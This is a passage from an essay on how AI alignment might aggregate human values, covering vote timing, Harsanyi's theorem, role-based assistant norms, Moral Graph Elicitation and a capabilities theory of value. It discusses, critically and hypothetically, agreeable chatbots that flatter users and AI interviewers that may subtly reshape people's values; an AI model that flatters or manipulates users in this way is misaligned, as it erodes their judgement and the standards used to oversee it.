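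The result of a vote can also depend on when it is held. Suppose 100 people vote on whether a chatbot should be frank or agreeable. Before any of them has used it, 55 want it to be frank. After a year with a frank chatbot, 60 would want that, but after a year with an agreeable one, only 40 would. A developer who asks first and follows the vote will release a frank chatbot, and a year later 60 users will want to keep it frank. A developer who releases an agreeable chatbot and asks a year later will find that 60 users want to keep it agreeable, so both developers can truthfully claim majority support.

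Asking people only once, before release, prevents a company from counting approval that its own product created. But it also locks people into rules they made before they knew what the product was like. Asking again lets them correct mistakes, though their approval at that point may show only that the rules are stable. It would be best to ask both before and after release, and to give people different chatbots in between. Huang and colleagues have already trained two models on different rules. Researchers could randomly assign people to use one or the other for six months, then have everyone vote on the same statements. The vote shouldn't come straight after a conversation, which can briefly shift people's values. A developer could rely on the result with some confidence only if the two groups voted alike.

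### Norms for a role

Some researchers want to aggregate something other than preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues begin with the best-known theoretical argument for adding preferences up, a theorem by Harsanyi. It assumes that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone's:

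U(*x*) = *w*₁U₁(*x*) + *w*₂U₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙUₙ(*x*)

They object that people cannot always compare their options, and that it's unclear how to compare utility between people or even between different times in one person's life. For example, the theorem does not determine which of Rosa's two rankings should go into the sum.

They also point out that a survey can collect the wrong kind of preference. If developers ask people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but this doesn't show that they think it would be right. A fairer rule might give the copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice insults aimed at a minority, a developer who weights every rating equally will train a chatbot that insults that minority. She might do better to give more weight to ratings from the people the insults affect.

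Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose aligning an AI assistant with the standards of a good assistant. They think developers already do something like this without saying so, because raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they like it. On their account, a good assistant admits that it may not know what a person wants and doesn't claim to know the answer to a hard choice that is hers to make. It lets her values change through reflection and experience but does not manipulate them, and it may refuse to help her harm others.

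These standards partly avoid the circularity, because they don't change whenever a user's preferences do. A doctor who gets a patient addicted to painkillers has failed as a doctor, even if the patient now wants nothing else. An agreeable chatbot could similarly fail as an assistant even if its users voted to keep it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should decide collectively what makes an assistant good. But people who have grown up with agreeable chatbots may think that a good assistant never contradicts them and that a frank one is badly designed. Chatbots could therefore change the standards used to judge them, though probably more slowly than they change preferences, because people can compare those standards with the older ones for doctors and teachers. People would have less to compare with for a role that has no human equivalent, such as a companion that is available all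 day and never has needs of its own.

### Values with their reasons

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that preferences leave out the most useful information, namely people's reasons for having them. A man who puts his career before his family has the same ranking whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure. They also object to written rules like those in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The public's statement "The AI should be fun", for example, doesn't tell a developer what to do in any particular case. They propose what they call thick models of value, which record how a person's values fit together and what justifies them. They hope to use this record to distinguish changes of values that a person has good reason to accept from changes caused by manipulation or outside pressure.

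Their main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of what the Bible says. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, they mentioned considerations such as whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one of these values to another. The researchers combine the judgements into a graph to find the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% said both the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

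This method can reveal agreement that a vote for or against abortion would hide. Knowing people's reasons also makes a change in their values easier to assess. If a user now prefers an agreeable chatbot because she has found that criticism makes her give up, we can check whether criticism has that effect on her. If her only reason is that she is used to it, we have less cause to treat the change as an improvement.

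The interview can also change the preferences it is meant to record. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with a chatbot, it is hard to distinguish what a person would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted at the chatbot's suggestion. They make this point against methods that record values as plain text, but it applies to their own interviewer too. A participant who starts with a Bible verse and ends up talking about mentors may have discovered what mattered to her all along or picked up the interviewer's way of talking. The 89% who approved had already been through the process, so we can't tell from their approval which happened. Researchers could find out more by using several interviewers, including humans and models from different companies, and checking whether people arrive at the same values with each.

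Judgements of wisdom can also run into the problem in Arrow's theorem. A group could think that honesty is wiser than tact, tact wiser than loyalty, and loyalty wiser than honesty. An algorithm can still pick a winner from a graph with such a cycle, but its designer has to choose the rule for doing so.

### Capabilities

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, shares Satz's worry about changing preferences and notes that AI systems can become very good at satisfying wants they helped create. She instead defines a system's value by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Her theory accounts for who gains and who loses, and she treats prices and profits as useful but incomplete evidence of value.

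Ruan's theory also sets minimum levels below which a gain of one kind cannot make up for a loss of another. If a chatbot saves its users ten hours a week but leaves many of them unable to cope with ordinary disagreement, a cost-benefit analysis that priced both effects might show a net gain. On Ruan's theory, a loss that took people below the minimum would count against the chatbot however much time it saved.

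Like Sen's capabilities, this standard stays the same when people stop minding what they have lost. Researchers could test whether users of an agreeable chatbot can still take criticism from a colleague, and the result would not depend on whether the users want to be able to. Some of the theory's other dimensions are much harder to test. For example, people who disagree about whether a society has achieved the "collective expansion of consciousness" may have no way to settle the matter.

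Before anyone can apply Ruan's theory, a legitimate decision procedure, rather than a formula, has to settle whose flourishing counts, which dimensions to include, what to compare the system with, and where to set the minimum levels. There should be little dispute about the worst harms, but the procedure will have to consult people about less obvious capabilities, and AI systems may already have influenced those people. If voters who have spent years with agreeable chatbots see no point in being able to take criticism, they may leave that ability off the list, and nobody will then measure whether people are losing it.
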